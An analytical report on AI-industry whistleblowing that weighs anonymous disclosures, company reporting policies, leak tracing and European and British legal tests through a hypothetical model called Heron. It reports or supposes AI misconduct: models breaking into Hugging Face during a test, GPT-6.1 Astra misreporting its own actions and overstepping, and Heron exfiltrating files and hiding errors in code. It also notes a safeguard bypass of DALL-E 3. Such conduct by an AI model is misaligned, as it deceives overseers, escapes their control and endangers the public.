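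If two dozen people say that staff are arguing about whether to release a model, we can be fairly confident that they are, but their accounts are weaker evidence that the model is uncontrollable. Some may have run the tests themselves, while others may have heard about them in a meeting. If all 24 attended the same presentation, their accounts would amount to one observation. Mills's sources also included people outside the two companies, so they were not all employees. The one researcher she quoted at length was predicting what would happen if models became smarter than people, which she noted had not happened yet.

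Other disclosures by the companies make parts of the story more plausible. OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Mills also pointed to the models' mathematical achievements, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. These achievements are evidence that the internal models are powerful, but not that they are hard to control.

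There is also some evidence that unreleased models were not far beyond anything on the market. In Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was only slightly ahead of the company's previous best model on a broad index of capabilities. But the report covered only the period up to mid-July, and the companies may have trained much stronger models by November.

The sources' motives are also open to interpretation. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and warning that the best products may never go on sale is bad for the share price, which makes the warning more believable. A sceptic could answer that calling a model "too powerful to release" is also flattering publicity, but that objection is harder to apply to the employees who wanted training to stop altogether.

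Politicians responded quickly. IBTimes UK reported that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price for the first time that morning, before the market opened. The timing suggests the article may have caused the fall, but nobody has shown that it did.

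### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's count

AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. It notes that these outnumber the named cases it had documented over almost a decade. The count can't show whether anonymous disclosure is rising steeply or whether about half of all anonymous complaints concern safety.

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of employees who had concerns or the number of disclosures they made. Suppose that 500 employees across the industry are worried about a test result. Of these, 460 tell a manager or keep quiet, 30 write to a regulator in confidence, and 10 talk to reporters, who publish four stories. Someone who collects news stories will find four cases. If newspapers hire more technology reporters and publish eight stories the next year, the number of cases will double even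 if the number of worried employees stays the same.

AIWI's selection also affects the ratio. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which 16 were anonymous and six had named whistleblowers. The count also depends on what one calls a safety concern. The 16 anonymous cases include xAI's unexpected contract with the Pentagon and delays to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Only two of the 16 deal mainly with an unreleased model. One is the Financial Times story about o3, and in the other, Meta engineers said that Llama 4 Behemoth wasn't ready. The totals for each company are uncertain too, because AIWI attributed six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI in its announcement, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

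AIWI compiled its database from public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm the information. The database is a useful guide to what journalists have reported, but a story is no more likely to be true because it appears there.

We should be careful with AIWI's account of consequences for the same reason. It notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after former employees described the company's weak safeguards to the Washington Post. Police don't usually organise a raid in a few days, so the investigation was probably already under way. The evidence that a disclosure had consequences is much stronger for Meta's chatbot rules. In August 2025 an anonymous employee revealed a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

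### Checking an anonymous claim

Meta had little choice but to confirm that document, because it either had or hadn't written the text. An employee's impression of an unreleased model is much harder to confirm or refute. Outsiders can't repeat the test, and any version released later may behave differently. They also usually don't know whether the source ran the test, managed the people who did, or heard about it secondhand.

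Even a well-placed source may know about only part of a company's safety work. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the company compartmentalized information about its safety procedures, and wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised". An employee who saw one team rush through its work might not have known that another team was still testing.

Newspapers can do some checking on the public's behalf, since their reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are, can ask for documents, and can compare accounts. The companies' replies also help, because a company often disputes what a fact means without disputing the fact.

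| Disclosure | What later or separate evidence supports | What remains disputed or unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2022 | Little beyond the published transcript | That LaMDA was sentient, which Google rejected |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | The tests took one week, as a member of OpenAI's team confirmed | Whether a week was enough |
| o3, 2025 | METR had 15 days and used early versions, according to OpenAI's system card | Whether others had only days, and how much the final model differed |
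| Meta's red-teaming report, 2026 | The failure rates, from a company document presented in court | Why Meta didn't release the product |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the launch over deception and overstepping, as Jain confirmed | How often the model did either |
| Axios' report, 2026 | Related incidents that the companies disclosed separately | How common the failures are, and whether executives put profits first |

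Insiders' claims about dates and procedures have held up fairly well, and a company document or an evaluator has often settled at least part of the question. Their judgements are harder to settle. No document could prove that a week was too short, and most experts thought Lemoine's conclusion was wrong even though he had published his evidence. The most important claims in the Axios report, about models that researchers may be unable to control, have the least independent confirmation. That is a reason to investigate them, since the companies could answer many of the questions by letting an evaluator see the test records.

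Sources could make their claims easier to check by being more specific, but the details could also help their employer identify them. Suppose an anonymous engineer at Larkfield tells a newspaper that Heron is out of control, and Larkfield replies that it takes safety seriously. Readers can't tell who is right. If she says instead that Heron copied files to an outside server in 3 of 50 test runs on 12 January, an evaluator or regulator can ask for that day's records. But perhaps only five people saw those records, and Larkfield will know who they are. AIWI records that OpenAI has already built a custom version of ChatGPT to help trace leaks.

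## How do companies treat staff who raise concerns or leak?

If Larkfield identified the engineer who spoke to the newspaper, she would probably lose her job. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned, even if they had never leaked anything.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, meaning employees earn it in stages and normally keep what they have earned when they leave. But OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and its documents let it cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused. Those who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so they couldn't explain their silence.

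Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. In May the news site Vox published the terms. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision for cancelling vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. Vox then reported that he had signed documents containing the provision, though he may not have read them closely. Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

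Even if OpenAI never used its power to cancel equity, the threat could keep people quiet. A former employee who wanted to describe a rushed safety test had to risk her savings to do so. It's unclear how many people stayed silent for this reason. AIWI repeats a forum post's estimate that the clause bound more than 500 former employees, with only five publicly confirmed as released. More may have been released, since people don't usually announce that a former employer has freed them from a contract.

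### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven of them, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because these laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain. The letter asked companies for four commitments:

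- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

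The fourth request is the most demanding for a company because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, and shouldn't release confidential information unnecessarily. On those terms, a Larkfield engineer could publish the "fix after launch" memo if the board and a regulator had ignored her, but she wouldn't need to publish the working prompt.

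OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline, which OpenAI had introduced that April, only partly met the second request, because the company ran it and the signatories had also asked for a way to raise concerns with people outside the company.

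A month later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, received an anonymous complaint requesting an investigation into OpenAI's agreements. Luskin (2024), in a law firm's press release about the complaint, called the contracts illegal. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the complaint alleged that workers could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. If the allegations were accurate, the agreements were worse than a ban on public criticism, because they also discouraged confidential reports to the authorities. OpenAI said that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

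That October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the question of how much of this was public relations, since the policy was published after the row over the agreements.

### What the policies promise now

For most of these policies, the main evidence is the companies' own descriptions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected several of them in the survey behind its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It also checked what the public could read in its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The evidence for OpenAI is better because it includes the full text of the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January.

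| Company | Is the policy public? | Who may report, including contractors and testers | On what | To whom | Anonymously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, extended workforce and anyone else providing services, which probably includes paid testers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Managers, compliance, HR, legal staff, a hotline, outside authorities | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partly: the part on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and research partners, by its own account | Breaches of law or safety policy, other safety concerns, misleading statements | An emergency system, a general forum, an anonymous channel, outside authorities | Yes |
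| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | The same groups as Anthropic, by its own account | The same subjects as Anthropic | Internal offices and outside authorities | Yes |
| Meta | Only its code of conduct | Employees; terms for contractors and testers not found | Breaches of its code and AI safety commitments | An integrity line and other internal channels | Yes |
| Microsoft | Not found | Not found | Not found | Internal channels; details not found | Not found |
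| xAI | No | Employees; terms for testers not found | Breaches of law | Managers, HR, legal staff, outside authorities | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified |

The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from answers given in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute didn't assess Microsoft. A company marked "Not found" may still have a policy. xAI said it didn't publish its policy because the policy applied only to its employees (Future of Life Institute, *Survey Responses*, 2025). But those employees might want an outside lawyer to read the policy before they report anything.

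External testers have the least certain position. Anthropic told the institute that it protected research collaborators and academic partners, a group that might include an expert like Ines, but AIWI couldn't tell from the published policy how far it covered such people. OpenAI's policy says that anyone providing services to the company may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but its testing contracts apparently wouldn't let Ines contact a regulator voluntarily. OpenAI could remove the conflict by adding the policy's wording to its contracts.

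### What happens after a report

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, but it says its review of AI safety concerns is not a formal investigation. In that review, its compliance team asks internal or other specialists whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can then escalate the concern to senior leaders or a board committee.

If Larkfield had the same procedure, an engineer might report that a manager had postponed the repair of a dangerous flaw until after Heron's launch. The compliance team could close the case after finding that the manager knew about the flaw and had the authority to postpone the repair, even if the engineer had wanted someone to judge whether the decision was safe. A reasonable argument for OpenAI's approach is that employees often disagree in good faith about risk and a company can't reopen every decision. But AIWI's *OpenAI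 Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy describes no appeal.

AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. AIWI's main remaining doubts were whether employees could enforce the policy's promises in court and how independent the compliance team was from executives.

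The policies give much less protection to people who talk to journalists. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in answer to a question that mentioned accredited journalists, that it broadly protected external disclosures, but its accompanying note referred only to government agencies. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) still gave OpenAI the top score of 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists "media leaks" among its examples of misconduct and mentions possible protection for public disclosures only in its terms for the European Union, so the score is a poor guide for employees in the United States.

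### Tracing a leak

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to AIWI, staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with the company's internal messages, emails and documents to find out who had access to the leaked information. The Information relied on one anonymous source, so the details are uncertain.

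A search like this can narrow the list of suspects quickly. Suppose the newspaper had printed the engineer's more specific claim, that Heron copied files in 3 of 50 runs on 12 January. At Larkfield, 60 people might have read about the copying, 25 might have seen the number of runs, and 12 might have known the date. Perhaps only five people saw all three facts in writing. The source could still be someone who heard them from a colleague, but Larkfield would probably question those five first.

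OpenAI has legitimate reasons to investigate leaks, since an employee might be selling design secrets. But the same search would also find someone who had revealed a safety failure. It would be less useful against a person who reported confidentially to a regulator, because there would be no article to give the model. OpenAI says it cannot identify anonymous users of its hotline from metadata, the technical records that accompany a message. The facts in a report could still identify the sender, however, if only a few people knew them.

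### Disputed dismissals and a deleted post

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about safety and security measures with three outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive information. He said such sharing was common at the company. OpenAI objected to a line about its planning for highly capable AI by 2027 or 2028.

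Aschenbrenner believed the real cause of his dismissal was an earlier memo to board members, in which he had warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. The company had given him a formal warning for sending it. He said he was later told that the memo was why he was fired instead of warned again. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they hadn't led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

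Aschenbrenner agrees that he sent the document to outsiders, so the dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for doing the same. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar documents, but its records of those cases aren't public.

Microsoft's dispute with Shane Jones, one of its engineering managers, concerned a model that the public could already use. In December 2023 Jones reported that he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft told him to contact OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Jones later told members of Congress that Microsoft's lawyers had demanded, through his manager, that he delete the post. He said he complied but never received the explanation he was promised.

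Both companies said Jones's technique didn't defeat their safety systems. Microsoft added that it had strong internal reporting channels and had encouraged him to use them. An employer can fairly ask an employee to remove a working jailbreak from a public post, but it needs a better reason to make him withdraw a request to a board. Jones then complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about violent and sexualised images. AIWI says Microsoft kept the product on the market but later updated some of its safety features.

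The facts are even harder to establish in the case of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. She had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, call her a safety executive and say she had also raised child-safety concerns within weeks of her dismissal. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated. She denies the accusation.

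The timing is suspicious but proves little by itself. An executive responsible for safety may object to products regularly, in which case almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. We would need to know when the male employee complained, who investigated, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her had also been arguing with her about the feature. An outside investigator could examine this without publishing anyone's personnel file. The same questions apply to the two employees who linked their dismissal in October 2026 to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that link.

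Meta has gone furthest in publicly enforcing a promise not to criticise it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta argued that she had broken the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. According to the institute, each breach could cost her $50,000. Her case doesn't concern red-teaming information, but a Meta employee who has seen a bad test result may well think of it before saying anything. In 2026 the institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said the company's action against Wynn-Williams undermined it.

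### Evidence from 30 whistleblowing cases

Disputes at a few AI companies don't show how people usually report wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for evidence in other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to record who the whistleblowers were, whom they told, and what happened to them.

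Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, and the other half first went to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. These figures only partly support the common belief that nearly everyone tries their employer first.

The study gives many results as ranges because the sources were often unclear. For example, fear of retaliation had clearly discouraged 13 of the 30 people (43%) and may have discouraged another 12, which would bring the figure to 83%. By the same method, between 40% and 83% had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and between 47% and 77% had faced social pressure to keep quiet.

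The whistleblowers' fears were reasonable. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and about half had their careers damaged. At least 87% seemed to have some moral motive, although at least a third also held a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study can't show that rewards would make little difference.

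Beri and Baker describe whistleblowing as a long process that often involves several unsuccessful reports. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people report outside the company when nobody inside acts. Jones, for example, told Microsoft and OpenAI before he turned to the public, Congress and a regulator. An employee might begin internally because her manager may be able to fix the problem quickly, and she can ask without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

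However, the sample exaggerates how often internal reports fail, because people whose managers quickly fix the problem they report rarely become famous whistleblowers. Famous cases are also less likely to be anonymous, which may explain why only four of the 30 people sought anonymity. (Two of those four were later identified.) Beri and Baker acknowledge these biases, and point out that an earlier study with a different sample also found that whistleblowers turned to more independent recipients over time.

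AIWI found a similar pattern in its six named cases from AI and other technology companies, where everyone had tried internal channels before going outside, but it had chosen these cases from a much larger group. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that telling one's employer is riskier than going outside, because the figure, like AIWI's count of anonymous cases, lacks a denominator. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally, we would expect them to account for about 95% of retaliation cases even if going outside were equally risky.

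## Which disclosures serve the public interest?

Larkfield could fairly dismiss an engineer who sold Heron's weights to a competitor, but it would have a much weaker case for dismissing one who revealed that Larkfield had ignored a dangerous flaw. Both engineers broke the same promise of confidentiality, so a judge needs another way to distinguish them and usually asks whether the disclosure served the public interest.

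A disclosure can interest the public without serving the public interest. Suppose that Heron wrote an engineer a declaration of love during a test, and that Larkfield has a spreadsheet showing that its outside testers had only nine days. The declaration would get far more readers, but they could do little with it beyond enjoying it, because language models produce all sorts of text. A hospital could use the spreadsheet to decide whether to trust Heron, and a legislator could use it to question Larkfield. The European Court of Human Rights drew a similar distinction in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). It held that the public interest can't be reduced to a taste for sensation or for other people's private lives, and that wide interest in a subject doesn't by itself justify publishing secrets about it.

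### The six criteria of Guja and Halet

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether European states have violated rights such as freedom of expression. Its judgments contain the most developed test of when someone may break a duty of confidentiality. An engineer in San Francisco couldn't rely on those judgments, but we can apply the test to disclosures anywhere.

The test began with the case of Iacob Guja, who lost his job at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office after giving the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice. In *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression, and awarded him €10,000 plus costs. The Court also set out the test's six criteria, which it refined in 2023 in the case of Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg.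 Halet had given a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The companies' tax practices were legal, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for breaching professional secrecy.

The Court first asks which channels were available. An employee should normally tell a superior or another competent authority, and go to the public only as a last resort. She may skip the internal channel if it doesn't work, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if her complaint concerns her employer's core work. The last exception covered Halet. PwC's tax work was lawful and routine, so complaining to his boss would have been pointless, and the Court accepted that he could go straight to the media. AI staff can use this argument only when they object to the company's core work. A manager at Larkfield can fix a flaw that an engineer reports, but he won't close the company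 because she thinks nobody should build such powerful models.

The next criterion is the public interest in the information, which the European Court of Human Rights ranked by subject in *Halet*. Unlawful conduct has the most weight, then lawful but reprehensible conduct, then matters on which people disagree about whether there is any harm. Lawful conduct can still matter a great deal. *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary of the case law by the Court's staff, includes the case of a German nurse who lost her job after alleging poor care by her employer. She won, and the Court later described information about such shortcomings as vitally important. An actor who told journalists the terms of his contract lost, partly because he wasn't trying to uncover wrongdoing. Ines might therefore need to show that the secrecy of her contract hid something worse than an unfair contract.

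Information needn't be new to serve the public interest. Luxembourg's courts had objected that Halet's documents contained nothing "essential, new and previously unknown", since another PwC employee had already leaked some 45,000 pages. The Strasbourg judges answered that public debates aren't "frozen in time" and that later disclosures can still contribute to them. By that reasoning, the 2025 story about rushed tests of o3 could serve the public interest even though a similar story about GPT-4o had appeared nine months earlier.

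Authenticity is the third criterion. A whistleblower must check the information as far as circumstances permit, but she doesn't lose protection just because an honest and careful report turns out to be wrong. A doctor in Liechtenstein acted in good faith when he accused a colleague of killing patients, but he lost his case because he hadn't checked the accusation properly. A Larkfield engineer who studied a test log and misread it would have a stronger case than that doctor did.

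The fourth is harm, and here the Court made the change in *Halet* that matters most for AI. It had originally weighed only the damage to the employer, but it now considers all the harmful effects of a disclosure, including those on third parties and the public. PwC had claimed one symbolic euro in damages. Larkfield might also suffer little if an engineer published Heron's role-play prompt, but a stranger could use the prompt to hurt people, and that counts against the engineer under the revised test.

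The Court also considers good faith. A personal grudge or the hope of making money weakens a claim to protection, and a British prison officer who sold information to a journalist got no protection as a whistleblower. This criterion can be criticized, because an accurate warning is just as useful from someone who dislikes her boss. But motive can be evidence of reliability, especially if nobody can yet check the warning.

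The last criterion is the severity of the sanction rather than anything about the disclosure itself. The Court treats dismissal without notice as the heaviest penalty in employment law, and a criminal conviction can be excessive even if the fine is small. A judge might therefore let a company end a tester's access but not let it demand $50,000 for every critical remark.

None of the criteria takes priority over the others. The judges consider each one and then weigh them together, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In Halet's case, judges reached different results on the same 16 documents. The Strasbourg judges praised Luxembourg's appeal court for its diligence in applying the criteria, and a smaller panel of the Strasbourg court upheld its result in 2021. The Grand Chamber then found by twelve votes to five that the public interest outweighed the harm, according to *Case Law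 Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection* (Voorhoof, 2023).

### The four factors of Chesterton

British law protects some disclosures only if the worker reasonably believes they are in the public interest. In 2017, the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a complaint about pay could qualify. Mr Nurmohamed, a director at the estate agent Chestertons, had told senior colleagues that the company was overstating its costs by £2 million to £3 million, which reduced commissions for more than 100 managers. He said the company dismissed him for reporting this.

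Old Square Chambers' *Chesterton Global Limited and another v Mohamed Nurmohamed [2017] EWCA Civ 979*, a summary by a set of barristers, explains that the company wanted to exclude private grievances however many people shared them. A whistleblowing charity thought it should be enough if one other person was affected. The judges rejected both rules and decided to look at all the circumstances, especially four factors:

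- how many people's interests the disclosure served
- what those interests were, and how badly the wrongdoing affected them
- what kind of wrongdoing it was, with deliberate wrongdoing counting for more
- who the alleged wrongdoer was

Nurmohamed won, and we can apply the same four factors to the "fix after launch" memo. Heron may have millions of users, and the instructions could also hurt people who have never used it, so the interest at stake is physical safety. The manager knowingly postponed the repair, and his employer is a large company whose products many people depend on. Under *Chesterton*, this is a much easier case than Nurmohamed's, which was about commissions.

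The court's approach is also more favourable to the worker than *Guja* in two ways. She must have reasonably believed that her disclosure was in the public interest, but serving that interest needn't have been her main motive. Her lawyers may also defend the belief with reasons that hadn't occurred to her at the time. Old Square Chambers thinks this makes the test considerably easier to meet, but finds it unclear what exactly the worker must have had in mind. The Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* that she must hold the belief itself when she makes the disclosure.

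*Chesterton* has no factor for the harm that a disclosure does. Nurmohamed had complained only to senior people inside the company, so the judges had no reason to consider that harm. The role-play prompt would score highly on the four factors because it concerns the safety of a great many people, even though nobody should post it online.

### A test for editors

Journalists have to make the same judgement within hours, often without legal training. Most large British newspapers follow the Editors' Code, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation enforces through contracts with publishers. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* includes public-interest exceptions, which can excuse an editor who, for example, intrudes on someone's privacy.

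The code's definition of the public interest includes exposing crime or serious impropriety, protecting public health or safety, and revealing that an organisation has failed to meet an obligation. It also includes contributing to public debate and exposing the concealment of any of these matters. The most useful item for AI is protecting the public from being misled by what a person or organisation says or does. If Larkfield advertises thirty days of outside testing and allows nine, an editor can rely on this item without showing that Larkfield broke a law.

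An editor must also have reasonably believed that publication would be proportionate to the public interest, and be able to explain how she reached that decision at the time. Proportionality would rule out printing the text of Heron's prompt. The Financial Times similarly left out the name of the chemical weapon that GPT-4 suggested.

### When the danger is lawful

Courts and legislators mostly developed these tests for people who report wrongdoing. *When whistleblowing is in the public interest*, the law firm Dechert's note on *Chesterton*, explains that under British law, for example, the information must tend to show one of six listed types of wrongdoing, such as a breach of a legal obligation.

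A bad test result fits this pattern poorly, because a model can produce one without anyone having done anything wrong. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more alarming results than one that hardly tests. If Heron wrote usable laboratory instructions in 9 of 20 attempts and Larkfield then delayed the launch to fix the problem, the process worked. Launching despite such a result might be wrongdoing, though often no law forbids it.

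Legislators can deal with this in several ways. The narrowest is to protect only reports of illegal conduct. Employees can then get legal advice on what the law requires, and employers can predict which secrets they may keep. But this doesn't protect anyone who reports a danger the law does not yet cover, which was the main complaint of the employees who signed the Right to Warn letter.

American legislators often add a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. "Specific" presumably means that the employee can say what might happen and how, and "substantial" means that the harm is serious and likely enough to matter. The likelihood requirement is hard to apply to AI. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Heron's flaw contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Because "substantial" leaves open how to weigh likelihood against severity, one judge may say that the harm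 will almost certainly never happen, while another may multiply the two numbers, get an expected 20 deaths, and call the danger very substantial.

The broadest approach is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that there is a serious risk. A 2014 Council of Europe recommendation comes close to this by defining a whistleblower as someone who reports "a threat or harm to the public interest". The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council, has referred to this definition but declined to adopt a general one of its own. A narrower statute may also protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that her employer had broken the law, but the broadest approach requires only a reasonable belief that there is a serious risk.

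The three formulas would treat some findings at Larkfield quite differently:

| Finding | Illegal conduct | Substantial and specific danger | Reasonable belief in a serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield filed a legally required safety report two days late | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Heron wrote usable laboratory instructions in 9 of 20 attempts, and Larkfield will launch it unrepaired | Covered only if a law forbids this | Probably covered | Covered |
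| Heron hides some errors in the software it writes for Larkfield, and nobody knows what the effects will be | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| An engineer thinks the whole industry is moving too fast | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if she has particular grounds |

The late report shows that a formula based on illegality can be too broad as well as too narrow. British law avoids part of the problem because its list of "wrongdoing" covers more than the word suggests. One item, quoted in IBB Law's *Whistleblowing*, is that anyone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered", which doesn't require a breach of any law. The list also covers deliberate concealment of such a danger. A British engineer could therefore rely on the 9 attempts out of 20, but she might not be able to rely on the hidden software errors unless she could connect them to somebody's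 safety.

Developers could object that the risk formula would let almost any worried engineer publish almost anything, since many reasonable people who build AI disagree about its risks. The objection is a good one for publication but much weaker for confidential reports. If 50 engineers write to a regulator and 45 are mistaken, the regulator has wasted some time, whereas nobody can take back a dangerous prompt that one engineer publishes by mistake. So it makes sense to use the broad formula for reports to a regulator and demand more of engineers who go to the press, which is roughly what *Guja* implies by preferring an authority to the public. But this works only if the regulator has the power to act and does so in time.

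### Six disclosures compared

The table below applies the Strasbourg criteria to six things that a Larkfield engineer might tell a newspaper without permission. In each case, she acts in good faith and Larkfield dismisses her for the disclosure, so the verdicts depend on the other four criteria.

| Disclosure | Public interest | Harm from publication | Other channels | Authenticity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
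| Heron's launch date | Very low | Some commercial harm | None needed, as there is nothing to put right | Easy to confirm | Not justified |
| A working harmful prompt | High for the flaw, close to zero for the wording | Potentially severe, and mostly to strangers | Larkfield, then a regulator | Easy to confirm, which is part of the danger | Not justified |
| A summary failure rate before launch | High if Larkfield will launch without a repair, otherwise modest | Mostly to Larkfield's reputation | Larkfield and a regulator, if there is time | Good, if she also explains how the test worked | Justified if a launch is close and her warnings have failed |
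| Testing cut short against a published promise | High, because people may have relied on the promise | Little beyond embarrassment | Larkfield first, unless the decision came from the top | Very good, as anyone can compare the promise with the dates | Justified |
| A shelved model still in internal use | Low for its existence, higher if it has a known fault that could affect outsiders | Some help to competitors | A regulator or an evaluator organisation | Good with documents | Close |
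| General staff unease, without documents | An important subject, but thin information | Low | A manager, the board or a regulator | Weak | Weak as whistleblowing, though it may need little justification |

Most judges would probably agree about the launch date, the prompt and the broken promise. The promise is the strongest case because it hardly depends on anyone's view of AI. A judge who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated can still see that Larkfield promised thirty days and gave nine. The case would be harder if Larkfield had promised only "rigorous testing", because no number of days would clearly contradict that. GPT-4o's week of tests was roughly such a case.

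Judges would disagree about when the failure rate could be disclosed. Suppose the engineer tells her manager on 10 February and a regulator on 12 February, hears nothing, and goes to a newspaper on 1 March, two days before the launch. A cautious judge would say that 17 days is a short time for a regulator to investigate a technical claim. Another would answer that a warning after 3 March would have come too late for the first users. They might also disagree about how serious Larkfield's conduct was. Under *Halet*, disclosure has considerable weight if launching with a known flaw is reprehensible, and the least weight if it's a business decision about which experts disagree. The Court described that lowest category mainly in terms of public authorities, so a private company could argue that the category doesn't cover it at all.

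For the shelved model, much depends on whether the judge regards internal use as private. No customer can buy the model, and companies don't normally have to announce the tools their staff use. But OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face, and an internal model that writes software can affect everyone who later uses that software. Anthropic also announced Model 2, which makes it harder for another developer to argue that admitting such a model exists would be ruinous. The verdict would probably depend on whether the engineer could point to a particular fault.

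If the engineer says only that she and her colleagues are frightened, she may not have revealed any confidential information, and the Strasbourg court doesn't apply its whistleblowing criteria where there is no duty of discretion. She would then be exercising ordinary freedom of speech, although a non-disparagement clause might still forbid it. If she reveals a confidential internal debate, she needs a justification, and fear without supporting documents is a weak one. Judges could reasonably differ on how many colleagues would have to share her fear to make up for the lack of documents.

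### Labenz, Sora and Axios

Labenz's disclosures were largely justified. He asked OpenAI's staff about their plans before he went to a board member, which is about as high as an internal channel can go. His talks with friends are harder to defend, since none of them had any authority over OpenAI, but they did little harm and led him to the board. His public account in 2023 is the easiest to defend, because it came after the launch, left out the working prompt and showed how OpenAI had handled his warnings. It is weakest on authenticity, since much of it rests on his memory.

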